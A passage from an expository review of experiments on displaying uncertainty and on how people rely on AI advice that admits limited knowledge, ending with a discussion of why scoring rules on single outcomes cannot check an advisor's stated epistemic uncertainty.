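A bus app usually gives one arrival time, although the bus may come earlier or later. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 408 people used a modified version of a real app and decided up to 40 times when to go to the stop. In one version of the task, participants earned 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. The coins counted towards real pay, and participants learned after every choice when the bus had come.

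Each person used one of ten displays. One showed no uncertainty, and others added a chart or a sentence giving, for example, the time after which the bus had an 85% chance of arriving. The most successful was a *quantile dotplot*, which shows a forecast as a pile of dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. With 50 dots, each represents 2%, so three dots to the left of the 8-minute mark mean there is about a 6% chance that the bus will have gone by then.

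Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, so luck didn't affect the scores. By the last trial, people shown 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown no uncertainty (plausible range 2 to 8 points). People shown 50 dots also chose more consistently.

The 85% version of the sentence did about as badly as showing no uncertainty, while the 60% and 99% versions did nearly as well as a chart with 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that a single probability suits only some decisions. A rider may want a 99% chance of catching the bus to an important meeting but accept 85% when meeting friends. Similarly, the chance that at least five of ten orders arrive on time is little help to a buyer who needs eight.

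People with the best displays also improved with practice, by about 5 points over the 40 trials, while people who saw no uncertainty information or the 85% sentence improved little. A buyer who consults an advisor only once doesn't get this practice.

### Mistaking a precise average for a dependable result

The bus chart shows when a particular bus might come. Advice often gives a range for an average instead, and readers can confuse the two. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested this with an imaginary contest in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 meters on average, versus 100 for the standard one. Individual slides have a standard deviation of about 15 meters, so the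 special boulder wins only 57% of the time. To someone who cares only about average winnings, it is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars.

One group saw a 95% *confidence interval* around each average. The averages came from 1,000 slides, so these intervals reached only about 1 meter either way. The other group saw 95% *prediction intervals*, which cover most single slides and reached about 30 meters either way. The analysis included answers from 1,743 people.

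| What participants saw | Would pay for the special boulder | Expected to win with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 | 86% |
| Prediction intervals | 50 | 67% |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 57% |

Participants received a flat fee whatever they answered. This may be one reason both groups offered too much, but the fee doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

That difference comes from confusing epistemic uncertainty with outcome variability. A confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known. Measuring four times as many slides would halve the interval's width, but single slides would still vary by 15 meters. People who saw the narrow intervals seem to have read them as limits on single slides, and so mistook a precisely known average for a dependable result. A second experiment with 1,830 people supports this explanation. Participants placed 100 balls on a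 scale to show where 100 slides would land. Those who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but imagined too little variation, with a standard deviation of about 11 meters instead of 15.

Adding a description of the spread to the caption reduced the first group's offers only from 80 to 72. In the second experiment, people offered 88 after seeing confidence intervals and 70 after seeing the same intervals on an axis long enough to cover the results of individual slides. They offered 52 after seeing prediction intervals and 49 after seeing an animation of possible pairs of slides, shown one pair at a time.

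A buyer could make this mistake with supplier A. If A delivered 600 of its last 1,000 orders on time, the confidence interval for its on-time rate runs from about 57% to 63%. That narrow range could make A seem dependable, although four in ten orders arrive late. With B, a buyer might make the opposite mistake and take "30% or 80%" to mean that B's deliveries are erratic. Hofman and colleagues didn't test for this second mistake.

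Showing only single results doesn't solve the problem either. A 20-dot chart of the next order would have 12 dots for on-time delivery from A and 11 from B, but readers couldn't tell from it that B's rate is unknown. A second chart, of long-run rates, would put all of A's dots at 60% and split B's evenly between 30% and 80%. An advisor comparing two suppliers could easily show both charts, although Hofman and colleagues think that doubling the number of charts in every scientific paper would be excessive.

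### Looking at the gap and ignoring the spread

Even when a chart shows the right kind of spread, people may not use it. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) describes an experiment in which 622 people managed an imaginary sports team. In each of 32 trials, they decided whether to pay $1 million of game money for a player who would improve their chance of winning $3.17 million. A chart compared the team's possible scores with and without the player. Each person saw these scores as intervals, smooth curves, dotplots or animations, and in half of the trials a line marked each average.

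How much a player helps depends on the gap between the two averages relative to the spread of scores. A gap of 5 points almost guarantees a better result if scores hardly vary, but makes little difference if they often vary by 30. Yet of the 442 people who described their method in enough detail to classify, 62% mentioned only the distance between the two sets of scores. When scores varied widely, participants bought players too readily. When the averages weren't marked, the typical participant was willing to buy at a chance of winning 9.5 percentage points below the level that justified the price.

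Marking the averages increased this bias by about 2 points. When scores varied little, people were slightly too reluctant to buy, and the marks increased that bias by about 2 points too, although they removed it for dotplots with a narrow spread. Ignoring the spread was clearly a bigger problem than the marks.

This is a weak reason to leave averages out of advice. A buyer who looks only at the gap between 60% and 55% will choose correctly when placing one order but wrongly when placing ten.

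Kale and colleagues also found that the display people read most accurately did not always produce the best decisions. When the charts didn't mark averages, people's estimates of how often a player would improve the score were off by an average of 8.6 points with dotplots and 14.8 with intervals. But when scores varied widely, people made less biased purchases with intervals or smooth curves than with dotplots. A designer who tests only whether users can read a chart may therefore miss that it leads them to choose badly.

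### A forecast with a confidence rating

An advisor may want to show both a forecast and how good the evidence for it is. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, tested a display with both. Ninety people played aid workers who could spend $1,000 a night to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. If they sent none and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $6,000, so blankets were worth sending when the chance of freezing was above one in six. A dotplot showed the possible low temperatures for the night. Participants did 12 trials with the plot alone, then 36 with an added line of text that gave the forecasters' confidence as high, medium or low. The instructions explained that confidence might be low because, for example, the scientists had never forecast for that remote area before.

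As the stated confidence fell, people became more cautious and sent blankets even on nights with warmer forecasts. They took slightly more risk than was best when they saw no rating, and slightly less when the rating was low. The trials without a rating always came first, so practice may explain part of that difference. It can't explain the differences between high, medium and low ratings, which appeared in random order.

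We can't easily tell whether the extra caution was correct, because the rating had no number attached. Suppose the forecast averages 34.5°F with a standard deviation of 2°F. The chance of frost is then about 11%, and the blankets aren't worth sending. If "low confidence" means that the true standard deviation is about 3°F, the chance rises to 20% and the blankets are worth sending. Because a missed frost costs much more than unneeded blankets, someone who only maximizes expected value can have good reason to be more cautious when the forecast is less reliable.

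The same reaction would be a mistake for a single order from B, because a buyer who marked B down for "low confidence" would deduct for thin evidence twice. A reader can't tell from the rating alone which situation they are in.

In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues also varied the width of the forecasts. The 90 new participants adjusted to the width roughly as they should have, but the confidence ratings affected their choices less than in the first experiment. Depending on the width, between 32% and 41% of them took more risk when the forecast had a low confidence rating than when it had none. Their ratings of how trustworthy the forecasts were depended heavily on the stated confidence and hardly at all on the width. A confidence label may therefore change how much people say they trust a forecast without predictably changing their choices.

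### Several forecasts that disagree

A display can also show epistemic uncertainty by showing how forecasters disagree. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, used the blanket task with a loss of $5,000, so that blankets were worth sending at a 20% chance of frost. Participants first practiced on single forecasts with feedback, then saw forecasts from seven agencies, all described as reliable in the instructions. Some participants saw a separate curve for each agency. Others saw a *p-box*, which shows only the outer limits of the curves.

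The 156 participants behaved almost identically whether they saw every curve or only the limits. Those who saw every curve gave the best forecast a weight of 0.26 and the worst 0.74, while those who saw only the limits gave them 0.23 and 0.77. The researchers had expected the first group to average the curves and the second to rely mostly on one limit.

In one set of forecasts, seven agencies put the chance of frost at 41%, 30%, 24%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 6%. The average is 19%, just under the 20% threshold for sending blankets, so someone who treated the agencies equally would decide against sending them. With a weight of 0.26 on the best forecast, people would act as if the chance were 32%. But the average participant also didn't start sending blankets until the chance reached about 31%, which roughly cancels the excess caution. For this set, the average participant would be about as likely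 to send blankets as not.

In the models of ambiguity aversion, these weights would make the improved B, which delivers either 40% or 90% of orders on time, worth about 0.53, and the buyer would choose A at 0.60. Dembo and colleagues' participants, who divided money among assets, mostly gave the worst case much less weight than this. Attitudes to unknown odds therefore seem to vary with the task, which is another reason for an advisor not to build in a fixed discount. (Concern for the animals may have played a part here. At least 23 people said they were being cautious because they didn't want alpacas to die.)

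Sarma and colleagues showed 142 people 20 forecasts, 19 close together and one far from the rest. Participants mostly followed the cluster. They gave the mildest forecast a weight of only 0.14 when it was the outlier, and 0.64 when the coldest forecast was the outlier. The second weight would have been about 0.85 if people had ignored the cold outlier and averaged the other forecasts, so a single warning still had some influence.

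Following the majority makes sense if the forecasters work from separate evidence. AI models often don't, so a cluster of their estimates could make B look better understood than it is. A p-box avoids this, but it also hides agreement that users should take seriously. The advisor should tell the user how independent the estimates are, whichever display it uses.

Participants received no feedback on the trials with several forecasts, because Sarma and colleagues could not score those trials without first deciding how much weight each forecast deserved. Decision theorists disagree about how to assign those weights.

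### Words and numbers

Charts take up space, so many advisors will use a phrase to describe uncertainty instead. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that paid either 200 pence or nothing. A quarter of them saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and the rest saw it in the IPCC's terms, such as "likely". Each person named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them.

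Bodenberger and Thommes found that people who read "likely" asked for less money than people who read "75%". Those who read "likely" took it to mean 69% on average, but this lower estimate doesn't fully explain the gap. Even those who took it to mean 75–80% asked for about 23 pence less than the 75% group, after adjusting for age and sex. For "about as likely as not" and 50%, the gap was 14 pence. They found no clear difference for chances of 1%, 25% or 99%.

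They attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, since someone who reads "likely" as 75% still can't be sure that the sender meant 75%. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because each comparison included so few people. For "likely", the data fit anything from about 3 to 44 pence.

If the middle estimates are roughly right, an advisor should at least describe all options the same way. Fourteen pence out of 200 equals 7 percentage points of on-time delivery, which is more than the gap between the suppliers. An advisor that called A "about as likely as not" to deliver on time but gave B's chance as 55% could lead a buyer with one order to choose B.

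### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many scientists and officials worry that people will stop trusting a source that admits uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues examined this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

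On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 when no uncertainty was shown, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence about uncertainty. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A sentence also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while a range lowered it by 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

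In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much. The pattern also held for contested subjects. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no more than it affected others.

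The comparison between words and ranges isn't quite fair, because the sentence contained less information than the range. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no limits, so a reader could reasonably trust a number less after being told only that. Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because people ought to rely a little less on an uncertain number.

More worryingly, people paid little attention to how large the uncertainty was. When the researchers made the unemployment range half or twice as wide, readers thought the number was about equally uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. A buyer comparing suppliers has more context, because A's rate of 60% falls between B's two possible rates. But these experiments measured trust, so they don't show whether anyone would use a range to make a decision.

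### Nothing to gain from a trial

None of these seven studies let participants gain by trying an option they knew little about. In the bus and sports experiments, people saw the result of each choice, but every trial had a new bus forecast or a new player, with the odds already shown. They could learn to use the chart, but what they learned about one bus or player didn't help with the next. The boulder contest was a single decision, and participants in the blanket and lottery experiments couldn't use the outcome of one uncertain choice to investigate the same option further.

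The researchers therefore judged displays by how well people acted on the odds they faced, as a buyer with one order must. A display could do well on that measure and still lead a buyer with ten orders to choose A every time. A more relevant experiment would let people place either one order or ten with the same two suppliers. Some would see only the expected rates, others would also see B's two possible rates, and a third group would see all of this plus the value of a trial. Over ten orders, trying B and tracking its deliveries brings nearly 8% more on average than always choosing A, which is somewhat more than the difference between the best bus display and no uncertainty display.

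## How people respond when an advisor admits limited knowledge

When an advisor tells a buyer that it knows little about supplier B, the buyer also learns something about the advisor. The buyer may trust the advisor's estimate less, check it elsewhere or ignore it. The buyer may also follow it more readily because the advisor seems honest. Researchers have mostly studied these responses by measuring *reliance*, which is how far users move their own judgement or choice towards the advice.

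### Advice that comes with a range

Many advisors fear that people will ignore advice that sounds unsure. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies that tested this with 17,615 people. Participants predicted something, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw an advisor's best guess. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's, and accurate predictions earned money. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example 45 points. Others also read that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60.

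In the ten studies about sports, people chose the advisor's guess about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. Across all 12 studies, the difference went in this direction in 11 and was statistically significant in seven.

Most of these advisors were statistical models, and a range for a football score mainly reflects how much games vary. In one study that comes closer to testing how people respond to an admission of limited knowledge, a human advisor estimated how many of 100 people in an earlier survey had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. The true number was already fixed, so the range could only reflect the advisor's uncertainty about it. People chose the advisor's number 35% of the time when they saw no range and 41% of the time when they saw one.

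People responded the same way whether the advisor's range had a 75% or a 95% chance of containing the answer. They were right to, because the two ranges, such as 50 to 62 at 75% and 46 to 66 at 95%, describe almost exactly the same uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may care more about whether an advisor acknowledges uncertainty than about how much there is, but this comparison doesn't show how people would respond to an advisor who knew less.

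Giving a range also makes bad advice more persuasive. In one study where the advisor's guesses were random, adding a range raised the share of people who chose them from 31% to 35%. The effect came mainly from people whose own prediction fell outside the range, who may have concluded that they were far off. Falling outside the range is a good reason to switch only if the range is sound.

### Telling users what kind of uncertainty it is

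A user can't tell from a range alone whether the advisor lacks knowledge or the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people which it is changes how much they rely on the advice. In the first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 US houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. After each estimate, they saw a price range from a simulated AI system and could revise their answer.

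The researchers told half of the participants that the AI's uncertainty was "knowledge uncertainty," caused by a lack of similar examples. They told the other half that it was "data uncertainty," caused by variation in prices. Everyone had to pass a test on the explanation before starting.

The researchers measured reliance as

(revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

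where the AI's estimate is the middle of its range. Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range centered on $400,000 and moves to $350,000 has a reliance of 0.5. A reliance of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

In the study by Holstein and colleagues, people relied less on the AI's advice as its ranges became wider. This is compatible with the findings of Gaertig and Simmons, who compared advice with and without a range rather than ranges of different widths. People also changed their estimates much less when these were already inside the AI's range, which is reasonable because their estimates were consistent with the advice.

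The label made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.08), though reliance fell about 50% more steeply when the label was "knowledge uncertainty".

In theory, the label should affect how much users rely on advice. An ideal user would rely less on advice with more epistemic uncertainty, but would not rely less on it because outcomes vary. Unpredictable variation in house prices affects the user's estimate as much as the AI's, so it gives the user no reason to prefer their own. If the AI has seen few similar houses, however, the user's estimate may be better and deserves more weight. Likewise, a buyer has no reason to doubt the 60% for supplier A just because four orders in ten arrive late, but a buyer who has heard something about supplier B should give that information considerable weight against the advisor's 55%.

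An exception is when the user has information the AI lacks, such as that the house has a sea view. The user can then predict some of the variation that the AI treats as chance. The participants saw only four facts about each house, so this hardly applied to them.

### Showing both kinds at once

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. One group saw only the AI's overall range. The other group saw the range plus a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high".

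Average reliance was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the ratings, not a significant difference (p = 0.315). Among people who saw the ratings, reliance averaged 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, and at least half of the responses in the very high case ignored the advice completely. People reacted about equally to the two kinds of uncertainty, although most prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey said that the two called for different approaches. What people say they want from an advisor may therefore not predict how they use its advice.

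The ratings may have been hard to use because they showed how each kind of uncertainty compared with its level for other apartments, not how much it contributed to the range. A "very high" rating for knowledge uncertainty could therefore appear beside a range that came mostly from variation in prices.

In an exploratory analysis, Holstein and colleagues also looked at how often people rejected the advice. When uncertainty was high, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often than people who saw only the range. After a correction for multiple tests, the evidence was clearer for high outcome variability (p = 0.026) than for high epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). The researchers think the ratings helped people evaluate the advice more critically. That is possible, but they didn't test whether people were right to reject the advice, and by the reasoning above, outcome variability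 alone is a poor reason to reject it.

### What 80 people can show

A difference that isn't significant in a small experiment may still exist. An experiment with two groups of 40 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. Judging from the published figures, people's average reliance in the second experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 0.18, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.11 or more, and the observed difference was 0.029.

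The results are therefore consistent with anything from a fall in reliance of about 0.11 to a rise of about 0.05. If the true difference is 0.029, researchers would need roughly 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Gaertig and Simmons had the same problem with much larger samples. In a study of 1,166 people, a range raised reliance from 0.30 to 0.32, which they could not distinguish from no effect. They were able to detect a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 in a study of 3,622 people.

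The label could have had an even larger effect in the first experiment. Its data are consistent with reliance declining equally steeply for both labels, but also with it declining more than twice as steeply for "knowledge uncertainty" as for "data uncertainty". So Holstein and colleagues' results make a very large effect unlikely but don't show that people ignore the distinction.

A somewhat larger experiment did find a difference, but in the opposite direction from the trend in Holstein and colleagues' first experiment. In both *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025) and *More Than Confidence Scores* (2026), Asrzad, Tripathi and Li describe 240 people who predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. The two reports have the same task, two-stage design and number of people, so they probably describe one experiment and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

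The 2026 report found that showing either kind of uncertainty lowered reliance compared with showing only the prediction, and that outcome variability lowered it more. In the 2025 report, showing low uncertainty raised trust compared with showing the prediction alone, while showing high uncertainty reduced it. Users may want to know when an advisor is fairly sure, and they have to guess if it doesn't state its uncertainty.

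If people do discount advice more for outcome variability, they may be reasoning that the AI's prediction is worth little because nobody can predict such costs, but that reasoning applies equally to their own predictions. An advisor that tells a buyer "four in ten of A's orders arrive late, and nobody can predict which" may need to add that this is no reason to doubt the 60% chance of on-time delivery.

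### Doubts about a chatbot's answer

A chatbot usually gives a written answer, so users have to decide whether to believe it rather than how far to adjust a number. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no sign of how reliable it was, while others saw its sources, a statement of high or low confidence, or both.

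People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. One of the low-confidence labels was "30%", which literally means the answer is probably wrong, yet people still thought low-confidence answers were more accurate than not. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, which isn't surprising because they had little need for a confidence rating by then.

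People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another said the chatbot's confidence would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is close to what a statement of epistemic uncertainty should do. If an advisor says it is "55% confident in B", a buyer could reasonably take this to mean B's on-time rate, the chance that B is the better supplier, or the quality of the evidence.

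More specific doubts can have a much larger effect. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged recordings in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. The person couldn't see the board, and several pieces could fit a description such as "the pink piece". When participants read only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the message described the chosen piece and expressed doubt on some of the wrong moves, they accepted 36% of wrong moves and still 74% of correct ones.

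However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added the doubts themselves. They also tried basing the doubts on the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. People deferred to these doubts too, and Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such doubts could do more harm than good. A statement of doubt can therefore persuade people without being useful, as can a range around a random guess.

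### Whether users then check

A user who hears that an advisor is unsure might look for more evidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and the other three each saw a different kind, covering the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

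| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the steps made them check less. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, so greater confidence doesn't explain why they checked less.

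Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer's reliability without checking elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. People who saw the steps marked checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people who saw no uncertainty showed no clear difference. Fewer but better-targeted checks could be an improvement, but accuracy didn't rise, and the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty may have been too poor to direct people to the errors.

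The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the researchers also varied the format and how they calculated the uncertainty. They showed uncertainty about the whole answer as a bar, about the steps as a diagram of arguments, and about the words as colored text. They planned for 45 people per group, enough to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones. None of the displays identified a particular fact to check, whereas an advisor could suggest calling another of B's customers.

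### Users who stop saying "I don't know"

The mere presence of an AI's answer may also make users less willing to admit they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong.

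In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without the AI and 76 for people with it.

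Paying people for accuracy made them only slightly more careful. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. People without the AI declined to answer 41% of the questions, and people with it declined 8%. The shares of right and wrong answers imply that people without the AI lost about half a cent per question, and people with it lost about 6 cents. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined only 7% of the questions.

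Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to follow it until they learn otherwise. The experiments show how much harm this habit does when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is a mistake in ordinary use.

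The AI was also told to answer briefly, and the design never had it admit its ignorance. So the experiments don't show whether "I don't know what color the turtle was, but my guess is green" would have led more people to decline. A buyer who would otherwise have thought "I don't know anything about B, so I should find out" may stop asking after reading "order from A."

### Trusting an estimate and trying an option

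Most of these experiments measured whether people believed an estimate or an answer. A buyer choosing between A and B also needs to decide whether B is worth trying, and measures of reliance on advice don't capture that decision.

Suppose a buyer first guesses that B delivers 45% of its orders on time, then adopts the advisor's estimate of 55%. Reliance is 1 whether the buyer needs one order and should choose A, or needs ten and should try B first. Another buyer first guesses 75%, ignores the advisor and orders from B. Reliance is 0, but this buyer still tries B and may learn something useful without intending to.

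A trial can even be worth more when the buyer should rely less on the advisor's estimate. The buyer should accept the 55% estimate without question for the supplier with the long 55% record, but has no reason to try that supplier. The 55% estimate for B rests on much less evidence, so a buyer with some information of their own should rely on it less. That lack of evidence also makes a trial of B worth 0.035 units for each later order.

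If a buyer relies less on an advisor after it admits how little it knows about B, the buyer may therefore have understood that B could turn out much better or worse than 55%, or may have decided to avoid B because the advisor sounded unsure. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study had no way to act on the first reaction, because they could only change their price estimate or leave it alone, and couldn't pay to learn more about a house.

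Researchers could instead measure whether people follow a recommendation, such as "try B first". This is a better measure, but it counts a buyer with a single order who tries B as a success. It may also fail to show whether people understand the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which splitting an AI's advice into parts and adding explanations raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%. A response was appropriate if the person followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

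*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures information-seeking directly in a fact-checking experiment. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". Those who chose research then said whether they thought the AI was wrong or needed more information to decide. Their answers separate distrust of the advice from a wish to learn more, while measures of reliance combine the two. But researching a claim doesn't change it, whereas trying B means giving up an order from A, so willingness to do one may not predict willingness to do the other.

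Records of real conversations can't easily fill the gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records show what users write next, but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. For example, a buyer who replies "thanks" may then order from either supplier.

An experiment on this subject would need to record what on-time rate buyers expect from supplier B, how sure they are of that rate, and which supplier gets their first order. If the advice works, buyers with one order to place and buyers with ten should expect the same rate from B, but only those with ten should try B.

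## Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

When an advisor tells a buyer that B is equally likely to deliver 30% or 80% of its orders on time, the advisor is giving both an expected rate of 55% and a description of its uncertainty about the true rate. An evaluator can check the expected rate against delivery records, but the uncertainty is harder to check because nobody ever observes B's true rate.

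### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no event, the *Brier score* is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.55 that an order from B will arrive on time scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 if it does and (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 if it arrives late.

An advisor that really believes 0.55 therefore expects to score

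0.55 × 0.2025 + 0.45 × 0.3025 = 0.2475

If the advisor exaggerated and reported 0.60, its expected score would be 0.55 × 0.16 + 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.25, which is slightly worse. In general, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the advisor's real belief and q is the probability it reports, so it does best by reporting q = p. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the evaluator scored forecasts by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be 0.55 − 0.10q, and the advisor would do best by claiming that B is certain to deliver on time.

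The same formula holds with B's true rate as p. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) attributes the first term to outcome variability and the second to imperfect knowledge. However, an evaluator who doesn't know B's rate sees only the total.

Evaluators also test calibration by collecting all the orders the advisor gave a 55% chance of arriving on time and checking whether about 55% did. This takes a lot of data. Even with 400 orders, chance alone can move the observed share by about 5 percentage points either way, which is as large as the gap between B and A.

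A calibrated advisor may also know very little. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a language model would be fully calibrated if it ignored its input and always predicted each word's overall frequency. Similarly, an advisor that gave every new supplier a 55% chance of delivering an order on time would be calibrated if new suppliers as a group deliver 55% of their orders on time.

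### Why single outcomes are not enough

Suppose a second advisor is certain that B delivers exactly 55% of its orders on time. Both advisors give the next order a 55% chance of arriving on time, so they get the same score whatever happens. Testing them on one order from each of a thousand new suppliers doesn't distinguish them either. About 550 orders will arrive on time whether every supplier has a rate of 55% or half have a rate of 30% and half 80%.

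No other scoring rule can fix this. The probability an advisor assigns to a single order arriving on time depends only on the average of its beliefs, so the two advisors expect the same score for any given report. If a rule made "30% or 80%" the one best report for the advisor that believes it, that report would also be best for the advisor that is sure of 55%, which would then expect a better score by claiming uncertainty it doesn't have.

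*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) proves more general results of this kind for categories and continuous quantities, under some conditions on the loss. A rule can still be proper if it scores only the average of the report, as the Brier score does with 0.55, but then nothing the advisor says about the spread affects the score.

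One common way of training models is worse, because it penalizes honest reports of epistemic uncertainty. The model reports a distribution of possible probabilities, and its loss is the average loss across that distribution. Suppose an advisor reports that the probability of an order arriving on time is equally likely to be 30% or 80%, which averages to 55%. Its Brier loss is ½ × 0.49 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.265 if the order is on time and 0.365 if it is late, so its expected loss is 0.31. An advisor that reports "surely 55%" has an expected loss of 0.2475. The difference of 0.0625 equals the epistemic variance that the first advisor reported.

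*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that a model trained this way achieves the lowest loss by reporting complete certainty, however little data it has. Designers often try to prevent this by adding a reward for spread-out reports, but then the size of the reward largely determines how much uncertainty the model reports. The researchers simulated tosses of a fair coin and calculated the report with the lowest loss. They measured its uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain of the coin's bias) to 9.97 (every bias equally likely).

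| Weight on the reward | After 10 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 |

These results apply to models that learn their uncertainty by minimizing a loss on single outcomes. An advisor can still calculate its uncertainty from a prior with Bayes' rule, as in the supplier example. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a prior is unavoidable, but the evaluator then needs a way to check it.

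Single outcomes can reveal one further kind of error, in which mistakes about different groups cancel out. Suppose an advisor describes half of its new suppliers as "surely 55%" and the other half as "30% or 80%". If the first group delivers 65% of orders on time and the second 45%, an evaluator who pools them will find 55% and see nothing wrong. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes checking each group separately and calls this *epistemic calibration*. It is stricter than the usual check, but it tests less than its name suggests. Hoarau's condition requires the reported variance to match the squared error of the reported rates, which happens exactly when the group's average is right. An advisor that said "10% or 100%" about the second group would get the same result as one that said "30% or 80%", since both average 55%.

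### Two orders from each supplier

A second order from the same supplier makes the difference visible.

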